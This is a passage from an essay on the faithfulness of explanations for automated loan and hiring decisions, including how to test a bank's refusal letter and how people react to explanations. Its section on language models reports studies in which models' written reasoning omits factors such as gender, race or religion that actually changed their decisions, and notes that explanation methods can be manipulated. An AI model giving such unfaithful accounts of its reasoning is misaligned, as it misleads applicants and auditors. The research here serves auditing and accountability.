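*Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation, while *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its result. "Your employment history is too short" would convince many refused borrowers, but the invented bank's formula does not include employment history. A true reason, such as the age of a car, can also sound absurd. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences.

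*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An *unsound* explanation cites a factor that made no difference, like the employment history, while an *incomplete* explanation omits one that mattered. Incomplete explanations are harder to spot because everything in them may be true.

A reader cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it looks sensible. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy. They then trained the same classifier on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

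### Testing the bank's letter

Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with an opaque model that also uses the applicant's postcode. In its rejection letter, the bank lists her debts and late payments as the principal reasons and adds that it would have approved her without the late payments.

The most direct test is to make the stated change and rerun the model. Suppose a bank's letter tells a refused applicant that she would have been approved with no late payments. The tester copies her record, sets late payments to zero, changes nothing else, and runs the same version of the model that refused her. If the model still refuses, the bank's claim is false. If it approves, the claim is true, but the letter may still omit something more important.

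To find omissions, the tester has to change features one at a time, including those the letter does not mention. The letter is unsound if replacing the debt ratio it cites with the average applicant's hardly changes her score, and incomplete if changing only her postcode, which it does not mention, gets her the loan. The tester should also change some features together, because the effect of one may depend on another.

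Comparing cases can show that the stated reasons are incomplete. If a bank blames a refusal on the applicant's debts and late payments, but approved someone else with the same debts and late payments, those two factors cannot fully explain the refusal. A tester can also submit the same file several times. A fixed formula always returns the same score, but a language model may not. If a system refuses the identical file six times out of ten, chance is part of the real explanation, and a refusal letter that cites only debts and late payments omits this.

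Finally, the tester can fit a simple scorecard to the opaque model's past scores and read the reasons from that. This works best for finding odd cases. If the scorecard would have approved an applicant whom the model refused, something the scorecard does not capture probably made the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because two models can reach the same result for different reasons.

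| Check | Access it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model with the stated change | Her record and the same version of the model | The bank; an auditor or regulator who can run the model; the applicant only if the bank offers a calculator that uses the same model |
| Alter cited and uncited features | The same, plus a list of all the features and permission for many runs | The bank; an auditor or regulator who can run the model |
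| Compare repeated and near-identical cases | Many decisions with their reasons; for repeats, the model itself | The bank, an auditor or a regulator; applicants who pool their letters can make rough comparisons |
| Compare with a readable model | Past records and scores, and some statistical skill | The bank; an auditor or regulator who has the data |

None of these checks requires the model's source code, but all of them require the bank to keep the applicant's data as they were on the day of the decision. Most also require it to keep the version of the model it used. If the bank updates the model every month and discards the old versions, even a regulator with full powers cannot rerun the decision on her application.

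### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

The bank can run every check in the table but may prefer not to know the results. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial setting, because the bank wants its decision to stand and the applicant may want to overturn it. They contrast it with cooperative settings, such as when developers look for faults in their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

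Some researchers argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only different summaries of how it behaves, and that a bank can pick the one that suits it. For a common type of opaque model trained on a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Without writing anything false, a bank could send the one that is hardest to challenge. Explanation methods can also be made to misreport what a model does.

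Bordt and colleagues do not think an outside examiner solves the problem. An examiner who can run the model can check whether the explanations are consistent with it, but she would learn more by ignoring them and testing the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. With the source code and training data she could also rule out manipulation, but she would still have no standard for deciding which of several consistent explanations is correct. They conclude that in adversarial settings, explanations computed after the fact are either trivial or harmful.

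This is a strong argument against relying on a bank's explanations to expose discrimination. It is less convincing about a single refusal, since an audit of approval rates would not reveal that the late payments on an applicant's record were someone else's. The bank may choose a convenient counterfactual, though a false one would fail the rerun. Omission is the greater danger, so an examiner should look for reasons the bank left out as well as test the ones it gave.

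Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read, such as the invented bank's original formula. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

Accuracy is one obstacle to using interpretable models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, reports that models built from many decision trees outperform simple interpretable ones by enough that lenders are unwilling to give them up. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require opaque models, and says that most people never try to build an interpretable one. A lender that has compared its opaque model only with a basic regression has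 not ruled out that another interpretable model could match it.

Even if the model is readable, the bank chooses whom to compare the applicant with. But if she has the formula and her data, she can make other comparisons herself.

### Reasons written by a language model

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can read a loan file, recommend an outcome and write a paragraph of reasons. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model decided. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations come from genuine introspection, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones.

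Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), they asked models ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could support either answer. The models sometimes followed a social stereotype and used the weak evidence to justify their choice.

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

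To measure this more generally, they had another model change or remove one factor in a question at a time, and recorded how much the answers shifted. They then compared each factor's effect with how often the explanations cited it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations cited factors in proportion to their influence. On 30 questions about social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these results don't reliably rank the models, but all three models' explanations left out factors that influenced the answers.

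### Hiring and lending experiments

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés after changing only signals of race or gender, such as the name. They told the models not to discriminate. Once they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not acknowledge either factor for any of them.

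That experiment tested factors the researchers already suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others. They had one language model read a few applications and suggest factors that might affect the decision. They then created two versions of each application, differing in one factor, and checked whether the tested model decided differently and whether its reasoning cited the factor as a justification. They counted a factor as hidden if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

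Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found hidden factors influencing decisions in all of them. These factors typically shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. On loan applications, Gemma 3 27B favoured good English by 4.8 points and a formal tone by 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical ones. In one pair of applications that differed only in the applicant's religion, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

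An unmentioned factor is not necessarily unfair, and the edits may sometimes have changed more than the researchers intended. The method can also miss biases. When the researchers instructed a model to apply one secretly, they detected it 85% of the time. Still, to run such a search, an auditor or regulator only needs to be able to submit applications and read the answers.

A simpler audit checks whether the model's reasons match its decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that decisions and justifications often diverged. A recruiter could catch such contradictions by reading the output. But as Roy and colleagues note, consistency does not show that the explanation reflects what happened inside the model. The reasoning in the religion example would have passed this audit, because each paragraph supported its own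 decision.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) asked three small language models to predict whether real borrowers had repaid, and to say how each feature affected repayment. It compared their answers with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but high ratios counted in the borrower's favour in Gemma-2-9B's predictions. The answers and predictions agreed on the effect of the borrower's credit grade. SHAP values depend on how they are calculated, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the explanation is false.

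### Can a language model say what would change its answer?

A language model can also write its own counterfactuals, which are easy to test by submitting the altered case in a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, 97% of the suggested changes reversed it. When they asked for the smallest such change, only 36% did.

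The suggestions that changed the prediction were often useless. OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when asked to change a prediction about a house to "worth more than $1.5 million". A lender doing the same would tell the applicant that she would qualify with no debts and a very high income. When asked for more realistic changes, the models tended to suggest ones too small to change the prediction. An applicant who followed such advice could pay off part of her debt and be refused again.

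The best evidence for these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short profiles of people, such as patients or employees, and some moral dilemmas, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a very similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. Suppose the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it. The explanation would have removed 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 25%. Across the 18 models, the actual figure ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge.

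However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. Larger commercial models were not clearly better. These results are compatible with the hidden factors in hiring and lending, because an explanation can describe the main considerations well enough to predict most decisions and still omit a factor that changes one decision in 25.

Luo and colleagues try to make the decision fit the explanation. They ask a model for an answer and its reasons, delete everything from the question that the reasons did not cite, and ask again in a new conversation. If the reasons for hiring a nurse never mention gender, the model makes its final choice without that information. In one test with planted hints about the right answer, the correlation between how much a hint influenced the answer and whether the reasons cited it rose from about 0.3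 to about 0.9. On social-bias questions the gains were smaller and less certain. The explanation can still include reasons that made no difference to the decision. The method could also delete relevant information, such as an applicant's long record of paying on time, if the first explanation left it out.

### What can the bank truthfully write?

The answer depends on what the language model did. If the bank's scorecard made the decision and the language model only turned the results into a letter, the bank can give the scorecard's reasons as the real ones. It has to supply those reasons to the language model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models left to identify the important features themselves may name plausible credit factors that do not reflect how the scoring model works. The bank must also check that the letter matches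 the scorecard's reasons, because fluent writing can make an invented reason more persuasive than the correct one, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns.

The bank could also have the language model read her bank statements and record what it finds, such as two late payments. The bank would then apply its published formula to that record. Roy and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for hiring, in which the model assesses each qualification separately and a fixed rule makes the selection. The bank can then tell her what the model recorded and how the formula used it. The model may have misread a statement, but she can check the record against her own copy.

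If the language model recommended the refusal itself, the bank should not present the model's paragraph as the reason. If an employee weighed the file and decided independently, the employee's reasons belong in the letter, together with the fact that they saw a recommendation. Otherwise, the bank can report what it gave the model and what its tests showed. An honest letter might read:

> A language model assessed your application using your bank statements and credit report, and we followed its recommendation to refuse. We ran your application 20 times, and the model recommended refusal 18 times. Without the two late payments, it recommended refusal 3 times out of 20. Lower debt repayments also made approval more likely. We tested the other information in your file, and nothing else had a comparable effect.

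She would learn more from this letter than from a polished paragraph written by the model, and an examiner could repeat the tests. A U.S. lender would still have to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and these tests could help it identify them. If the results changed between sets of runs, or no factor made a consistent difference, the bank would have no accurate reasons to give her and should not use the model to make the decision.

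## Do explanations help people understand decisions, or only accept them?

A refused applicant may not understand a true explanation, or may accept a false one because it sounds sensible. Many experiments have tested how people respond to explanations, but most of the participants were taking advice from an AI system, not receiving its decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), for example, people who plan nurses' shifts welcomed explanations of the software's suggestions. But they did not accept more of the suggestions or feel more confident in their decisions, and they spent less time looking at the shift plan. In Maehigashi and Yamada's *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, people chose routes with an AI's help, and explanations did increase acceptance. Explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters worked better than ones of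 50.

A shift planner who accepts one suggestion can reject the next, but for a refused borrower, accepting the decision means not objecting to it. That saves her time if the refusal was right, but she may miss out on the loan if the bank made a mistake. An explanation that makes people equally content with right and wrong decisions therefore helps the bank more than it helps her. A smaller group of experiments puts participants in the position of the person affected by the decision, or measures how well lay people understand a model.

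### Can people use a counterfactual?

VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether people can use counterfactuals better when they give ranges instead of exact values. They recruited 252 American adults online to play loan applicants. A model trained on public loan data had refused each application based only on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. About half the participants saw exact values that would have led to approval, and the others saw a range for each feature within which the model was certain to approve.

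Everyone then answered twelve questions of three kinds:

- which of three changes was most likely to get an application approved
- whether an altered application would succeed
- which detail of an approved application would lead to a refusal if it changed slightly

People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw exact values. The partial eta squared was 0.47. This is the share of the variation in scores that one factor accounts for, leaving aside the other factors in the analysis. Researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large.

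The participants' accounts help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw exact values, 45 said they had judged an application by how close it came to those values, which is risky. Suppose the invented bank told its applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 3,000 euros and her current repayments. She might think 2,900 euros was close enough, but she would score about 473 and the bank would refuse her again. People who saw ranges more often checked whether each value fell inside its range, and some talked about how much "wiggle room" was left.

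Ranges had an advantage partly because of the questions people were asked. Only a range shows roughly how far a value can move before the decision changes, so people given exact values had to guess at some answers, however carefully they read. The result is a good reason to disclose ranges, but it is weaker evidence about which wording is easier to follow. When the researchers presented the same information in a table, in sentences or on number lines, understanding did not differ significantly, although people finished in about six minutes with number lines and eight with sentences.

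VanNostrand and colleagues gave every participant an explanation, so their experiment cannot show how much exact values helped compared with no explanation. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people, also recruited online, to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Others also saw a feature attribution calculated with SHAP, a counterfactual with exact values or a counterfactual with ranges.

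For the first 20 houses, participants saw the prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only those shown ranges came significantly closer than those without an explanation. Their advantage was 0.16 on the researchers' standardised scale, compared with 0.12 for exact values and 0.10 for feature attributions. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although the paper's abstract describes ranges as clearly superior.

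People can also estimate a price well without understanding the model. For the next 20 houses, participants saw only the house's details and had to guess the AI's prediction. None of the explanations made them significantly better at this. Later they chose, house by house, whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. When they could see all the details, people who had received ranges chose the AI more often than people who had received no explanation, even though the ranges had not made them significantly better at guessing its predictions.

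Deferring was reasonable, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But deference is of little use to a refused borrower, who needs to predict what the bank will do with her next application.

The two experiments are compatible because VanNostrand's participants had an explanation in front of them and applied it to the case it described, whereas Röber's had to apply what they had learned to new houses. An applicant who gets a letter with a clear range may well learn what to aim for but not much about how the bank judges people in general, and that could be enough for her own next application.

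### Feeling that one has understood

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) compared people's own reports of whether they understood a model with their test results. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 64 students of technical subjects spent half an hour exploring a model with inputs labelled only A to E, so that they could not rely on what they already knew about loans or houses. The software generated sets of counterfactuals on request. One group had fixed settings, a second had software that randomly varied which inputs it prioritised changing, and a third controlled those priorities themselves.

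| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Students in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Felt understanding, on a 7-point scale | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand (higher is more) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (higher is more) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students who could change the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did no better on the test and felt they had understood less. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the group with fixed settings may have had an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complicated mechanism. Alternatively, the controls may have shown students how much they did not know. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in tested understanding. Scores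 were also high in every group, which left little room for improvement.

Other experiments also found mismatches, in both directions, between people's test results and their own impressions. VanNostrand and colleagues report that when Cheng and colleagues (2019) explained a university admissions model to lay people, the participants did better on a test but did not feel that they understood more. Kölmel and colleagues report the opposite result from an insurance experiment by Bove and colleagues (2022), in which an interactive display made people more satisfied with the explanations but did not improve their test results. Röber and colleagues find that people in earlier studies consistently rated counterfactuals with exact values as useful, but that only some of the studies found an improvement in performance.

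In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who felt they had understood tended to score higher, but felt understanding and confidence together accounted for only 24% of the variation in scores. A bank that wants to know whether its letters work could therefore test customers with a question that has a right answer. It could ask the refused applicant whether she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of two. She would have scored 465, so the answer is no. If many customers answer yes, the letter is unclear, even if they call it helpful.

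### Do explanations make a refusal seem fairer?

Psychologists who study how people react to decisions distinguish several kinds of perceived fairness. *Informational fairness* is how good people consider the information they received, and *procedural fairness* is how fair they consider the process. People also judge whether the outcome was deserved.

Binns and colleagues applied these ideas to automated decisions in 2018. They showed 325 people in Britain invented cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all of which ended badly for the person concerned. Each participant saw only one style of explanation or none. The differences between the cases were large enough to obscure any effect of the explanations. In a further experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style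 did affect how just the decisions seemed, but refused applicants rarely get to compare explanations in this way.

The researchers also interviewed 19 people while they read such cases. Several were more willing to endorse a refusal when the explanation offered a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less. Others objected to judging a person by statistics about other people, or complained that there was no room to negotiate. One participant said of a statistic about women's frozen accounts, "That gives you nothing".

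Lee and colleagues' *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) studied groups of people who used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Telling people which standard of fairness the algorithm followed did not make the division seem fairer. Explaining the result made it seem fairer to some and less fair to others, but letting the group change the division reliably made it seem fairer. The participants could talk to the people they were dividing goods with, so the finding may not carry over to a bank's decisions about its customers. Still, it suggests that some control over a decision can matter more than an explanation of it.

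Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations and control together. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The descriptions differed in three other ways:

- Some participants saw how much each feature had counted and what would have led to approval. Others saw only which information the bank had asked for.
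- In some versions, an employee checked the cases in which the software was unsure. In others, the process was fully automatic.
- Kim could challenge the refusal and add information, ask a human to decide afresh, or do neither.

Explanations considerably raised informational fairness (partial eta squared = 0.22), and a way to contest the decision raised procedural fairness (partial eta squared = 0.14). Neither the employee's checks nor the purpose of the loan had a detectable effect.

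The effect of explanations is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured it by asking whether the bank's information was thorough, reasonable, tailored to Kim and likely to make Kim understand. People who had received an explanation could be expected to rate the information higher than people who had received none. The same is partly true of contestation, which had its largest effect on the question of whether the decision could be corrected.

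People's ratings of the decision's overall fairness depended more on the process than on the information, with regression coefficients of 0.87 for procedural fairness and 0.27 for informational fairness. Participants felt Kim had more of a voice when Kim could challenge the refusal, but their average ratings stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 with no way to challenge, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a human would decide again. A bank that improves its letters but offers no way to object is unlikely to convince many people that the process is fair.

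Public authorities may gain more from giving reasons. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach found that reasons make public decisions seem fairer. Their online experiment had 4,250 participants and covered decisions about where refugees should live, who gets a daycare place and who is admitted to university.

### Reasons that carry no information

If explanations make people more accepting by teaching them something, an empty explanation should not work. Ellen Langer and two colleagues tested this on people queuing for a photocopier, in a study published in 1978. When someone asked to go first with five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, about as many as when the person said they were in a rush. With twenty pages, however, only the real reason, being in a rush, increased agreement.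 People apparently pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake, as it is when someone is refused a loan.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use a program that recommended food. Explanations that contained no information produced about as much trust as real ones. With ten people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how strong it is.

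Two experiments by University of Tokyo researchers came closer to the situation of a person affected by a decision. The researchers told participants either that there was no explanation or, in general terms, which type was available, such as a counterfactual or a comparison with similar cases, but never showed them one. Some types improved people's attitudes to the decision, though none made it seem fairer in the experiment about tax inspections. The detailed results also differed between the two experiments. A bank might gain some goodwill by announcing that it explains its decisions, but it could hardly rely on this.

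An explanation full of information can also mislead if someone has adjusted it to suit the reader. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) first had 167 people make predictions without help, and inferred from their answers which factors each person considered important. The participants then made 50 more predictions, and could change each one after seeing the AI's prediction with an explanation. The researchers left the AI's predictions unchanged but altered the explanations, moving them in steps from the factors the AI used towards the factors the participant believed in.

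The effect depended on the task. When participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, they agreed with the AI more often once the explanation mostly matched their own views. When they predicted whether two people would want a second date, a slight adjustment toward their views was enough to increase agreement. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change, but their trust and satisfaction still rose.

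Yang and colleagues then told the participants what they had done. For the predictions about defendants, 71.8% found such adjustments unacceptable and 95.2% said that people should be told about them.

These people were taking advice. Refused borrowers may react the same way, though nobody has shown that they do. Suppose the invented bank's applicant already worries about her debts. A letter that gives only her debts as the reason will sound right to her, even though it leaves out the late payments. A company could end up sending such a letter unintentionally if it tests several versions and keeps the one customers like best, because that version may give the reasons they already believe.

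### When the decision is biased or wrong

A good explanation of a bad decision should make the decision seem less fair. An experiment could test this by giving some people a correct refusal and others a mistaken one, and explaining the refusal to half of each group. If the explanation works, it should lower fairness ratings for the mistaken refusal but not for the correct one. Most experiments on perceived fairness vary the explanation but not the quality of the decision, so a higher rating could mean that people understood the decision or that the explanation only made them more willing to accept it.

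*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) comes close to testing this, though its participants were in the lender's position and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down borrowers for being women or not being white, participants overrode its recommendations more often, even though following them was more profitable. So explanations can expose bias to people who are willing to read them. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. According to a summary by the research institute Harvard D3, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap nearly vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information.

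A refused applicant has the opposite incentive to Chan's lenders. A sign of bias could help her, so she would probably look harder for one, though she might not recognise it. In interviews by Binns and colleagues, one person objected to a decision because nobody chooses their gender. Another accepted an insurer's refusal to give a young man a cheap policy, reasoning that young men have more accidents. Both had noticed the role of gender, but they disagreed about whether it was a good reason.

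Some people may trust a biased system more because it explains itself. Röber and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which people who were less aware of gender stereotypes were more likely to trust a system with gender-biased explanations. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model weighs its features made them better at predicting its behaviour but worse at noticing its errors.

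Some evidence from people judging decisions about individuals suggests that more information also makes them more critical. Yurrita and colleagues report that in an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, fuller explanations improved people's opinion of the information but led them to question how the process used certain factors. Such questioning is desirable if the factors deserve it, even though it may leave the lender with a less satisfied customer.

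Such mixed results would make sense if, as *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes, people judge fairness mainly by their own picture of how a system works, and that picture is often incomplete or wrong. An explanation would then change people's judgment only as far as it changed that picture. If the invented bank's letter never mentioned postcodes, the applicant would not object to the model's use of hers, and her fairness rating would be sincere but based on a mistaken idea of how the model works.

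### What do people say they want to be told?

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) studied which explanations people prefer in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*. They used *conjoint analysis*, a method that infers what people value from their choices between options that differ in several ways at once. Each question showed two explanations of a decision about a fictional customer, and respondents chose the one they would prefer in that person's position. The explanations were either counterfactuals or lists of features in order of importance, contained three or six features, and named either specific items or broader categories.

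An initial survey of 216 Americans covered online advertisements and refused loans. A second, of 960 people, covered approved and refused loans for laptops and houses. After an approval, people clearly preferred lists to counterfactuals, which makes sense because few successful borrowers wonder what would have led to a refusal. After a refusal, neither format was significantly more popular. People always preferred specific items to broad categories for loans, but preferred the categories for advertisements.

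Respondents also generally preferred six features to three, except for refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant. The official commentary on American credit notices states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Both can be true, because people may like a longer list without getting more use out of it, and the survey did not test understanding. But lenders cannot justify short letters by claiming that people are known to dislike detail.

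Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a refused home loan. Overall, 43% preferred a combination of feature attribution and counterfactuals, and no other kind was the favourite of more than 16%. Participants said that the attribution showed them how the bank had reached its decision and the counterfactuals showed them what had mattered to this result.

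In the main experiment, 115 of the 133 people who received no explanation wrote that the bank should say how it used the information or why it refused the loan, and 34 wanted it to suggest what Kim could do instead. Among the 134 who received an explanation, 51 asked for more about the process or the software, while another 23 warned that more detail could make the explanation harder to understand. A short letter with the main reasons and a link to the full calculation might satisfy both groups.

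People also ask why a model uses the criteria it does, which neither lists nor counterfactuals explain. In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the model required the values it did. Some counterfactuals were odd, such as one in which the model would have approved a *larger* loan. One participant wrote that the reason for the refusal was clear, "but WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". A few suspected that the lender was predatory. A lender can have an innocent reason for such a requirement, for example that small loans do not earn enough to cover its costs, but the participants had no way of knowing. The complainant in Hesse who asked about the flat wanted the same kind of answer. Kolářová and Schmude argue that people also need this rationale to contest a decision.

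### Invented refusals and paid participants

No participant in these experiments was refused a real loan, and most of those who stood in for the people affected by decisions judged what had happened to someone else, such as a loan applicant named Kim. Yurrita and colleagues chose this design because people tend to consider a decision fairer when it goes their way, which can hide the effect of an explanation. The experiment therefore leaves out the disappointment of a real refusal. Applicants who have just been refused may see an excuse in an explanation they would have found reasonable in Kim's case.

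Participants may also read less carefully than someone who needs the money. In the largest experiment by Binns and colleagues, people took an average of seven and a half minutes to judge twelve cases, or less than 40 seconds each. Röber and colleagues paid £1.50 for about 25 minutes' work, with a chance to win a £50 gift card. VanNostrand and colleagues paid better and added up to two dollars for correct answers, which probably made people try harder. Even so, someone whose mortgage is at stake might spend an evening on the letter or show it to a friend who works at a bank.

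The experiments were also easier than real life in other ways. VanNostrand and colleagues taught participants how to read the explanations before testing them, and excluded two people who failed too many simple recall questions. The Karlsruhe researchers excluded six students who failed a short test on counterfactuals. Nearly everyone in the house-price experiment had a university degree. Banks cannot exclude confused customers, and many people who deal with benefits offices find any official letter difficult.

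These differences could affect understanding in opposite ways, so it is hard to say whether real applicants would understand more or less than the participants did. Lenders already send refusal letters, so they could find out by sending two truthful versions at random and asking recipients a few factual questions a week later. They would also need to ask whether the data in the letter were correct. If one version left more people satisfied but led fewer of them to notice a late payment that wasn't theirs, the lender should send the other version.

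## Do explanations help people contest a decision or obtain a different one?

To overturn a refusal, an applicant has to show that the decision was wrong, not just that the file contains an error. For example, if the applicant at the invented bank proves that one of her two late payments belongs to someone else, she still won't get the loan, because she has to disprove both.

### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

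Freiesleben and colleagues begin with what the decision-maker wants to know. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let $y=1$ stand for an applicant who would repay and $y=0$ for one who would not. Ideally the bank would approve exactly those with $y=1$, but it can't observe this in advance. It therefore decides how probable repayment must be, sets a threshold $\tau$, and relies on a model and its own records to estimate the probability. That gives three decisions, where 1 means approval:

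$$d^*=y \qquad\quad d(x)=1 \text{ if } p(x)>\tau \qquad\quad \hat d(\tilde x)=1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's true data and $\tilde x$ is the data on file. The true probability that someone with data $x$ repays is $p(x)$, and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of that probability. The bank's actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, is *normatively contestable* if it differs from $d^*$, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from $d(x)$.

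A decision can be epistemically correct for everyone with the same data and still be normatively contestable for most of them. Suppose the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 90%, and 80% of people with the applicant's data would repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct because it follows from the bank's policy and the facts about people like her. But four out of five such people would have repaid, so their refusals are normatively contestable. None of them can prove they would have repaid, because the bank never gave them a loan.

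Both definitions hold the bank to its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because people settle most disputes by negotiation, not in court, and a bank can hardly dismiss an appeal to its own aims. But the definitions do not help someone who rejects those aims or the criteria, like the complainant in Hesse. Under broader accounts, such as *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), organisations should build in ways to criticise a system from the outset.

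### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues studied three kinds of explanation mathematically. They found that even when common sense is right, comparing a model's explanation with it reveals only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. Many writers assume that people can find a model's mistakes by making this comparison.

Suppose a second applicant at the invented bank has the same debt ratio, late payments and time at his address as the first, but earns 3,475 euros. He scores 479, and the bank gives him a counterfactual explanation, saying that he would have got the loan with an income of 3,500 euros. He objects that 25 euros a month can't separate good borrowers from bad ones. If he is right, the bank should make the same decision at both incomes, so one of its decisions is wrong. But the wrong one may be the approval at 3,500 euros, in which case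 the bank was right to refuse him.

LIME, which fits a simple linear formula around one person's record, gives even weaker evidence. Suppose its weights indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which looks absurd. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities for similar records must be wrong. But the errors could be just one percentage point and affect only people far below the approval threshold, so correcting them would change no decision.

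*Anchors*, a method from 2018, finds conditions under which the model almost always gives similar people the same result, such as "refused if debts exceed 35% of income". An applicant might believe that a high salary is enough to justify approving a loan. If she is right, and enough similar people have both a high salary and high debts, the bank must have wrongly refused some of them, though not necessarily her.

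Common sense is also often mistaken. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be nearly identical, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to have the same limits, but proved their results only for these three.

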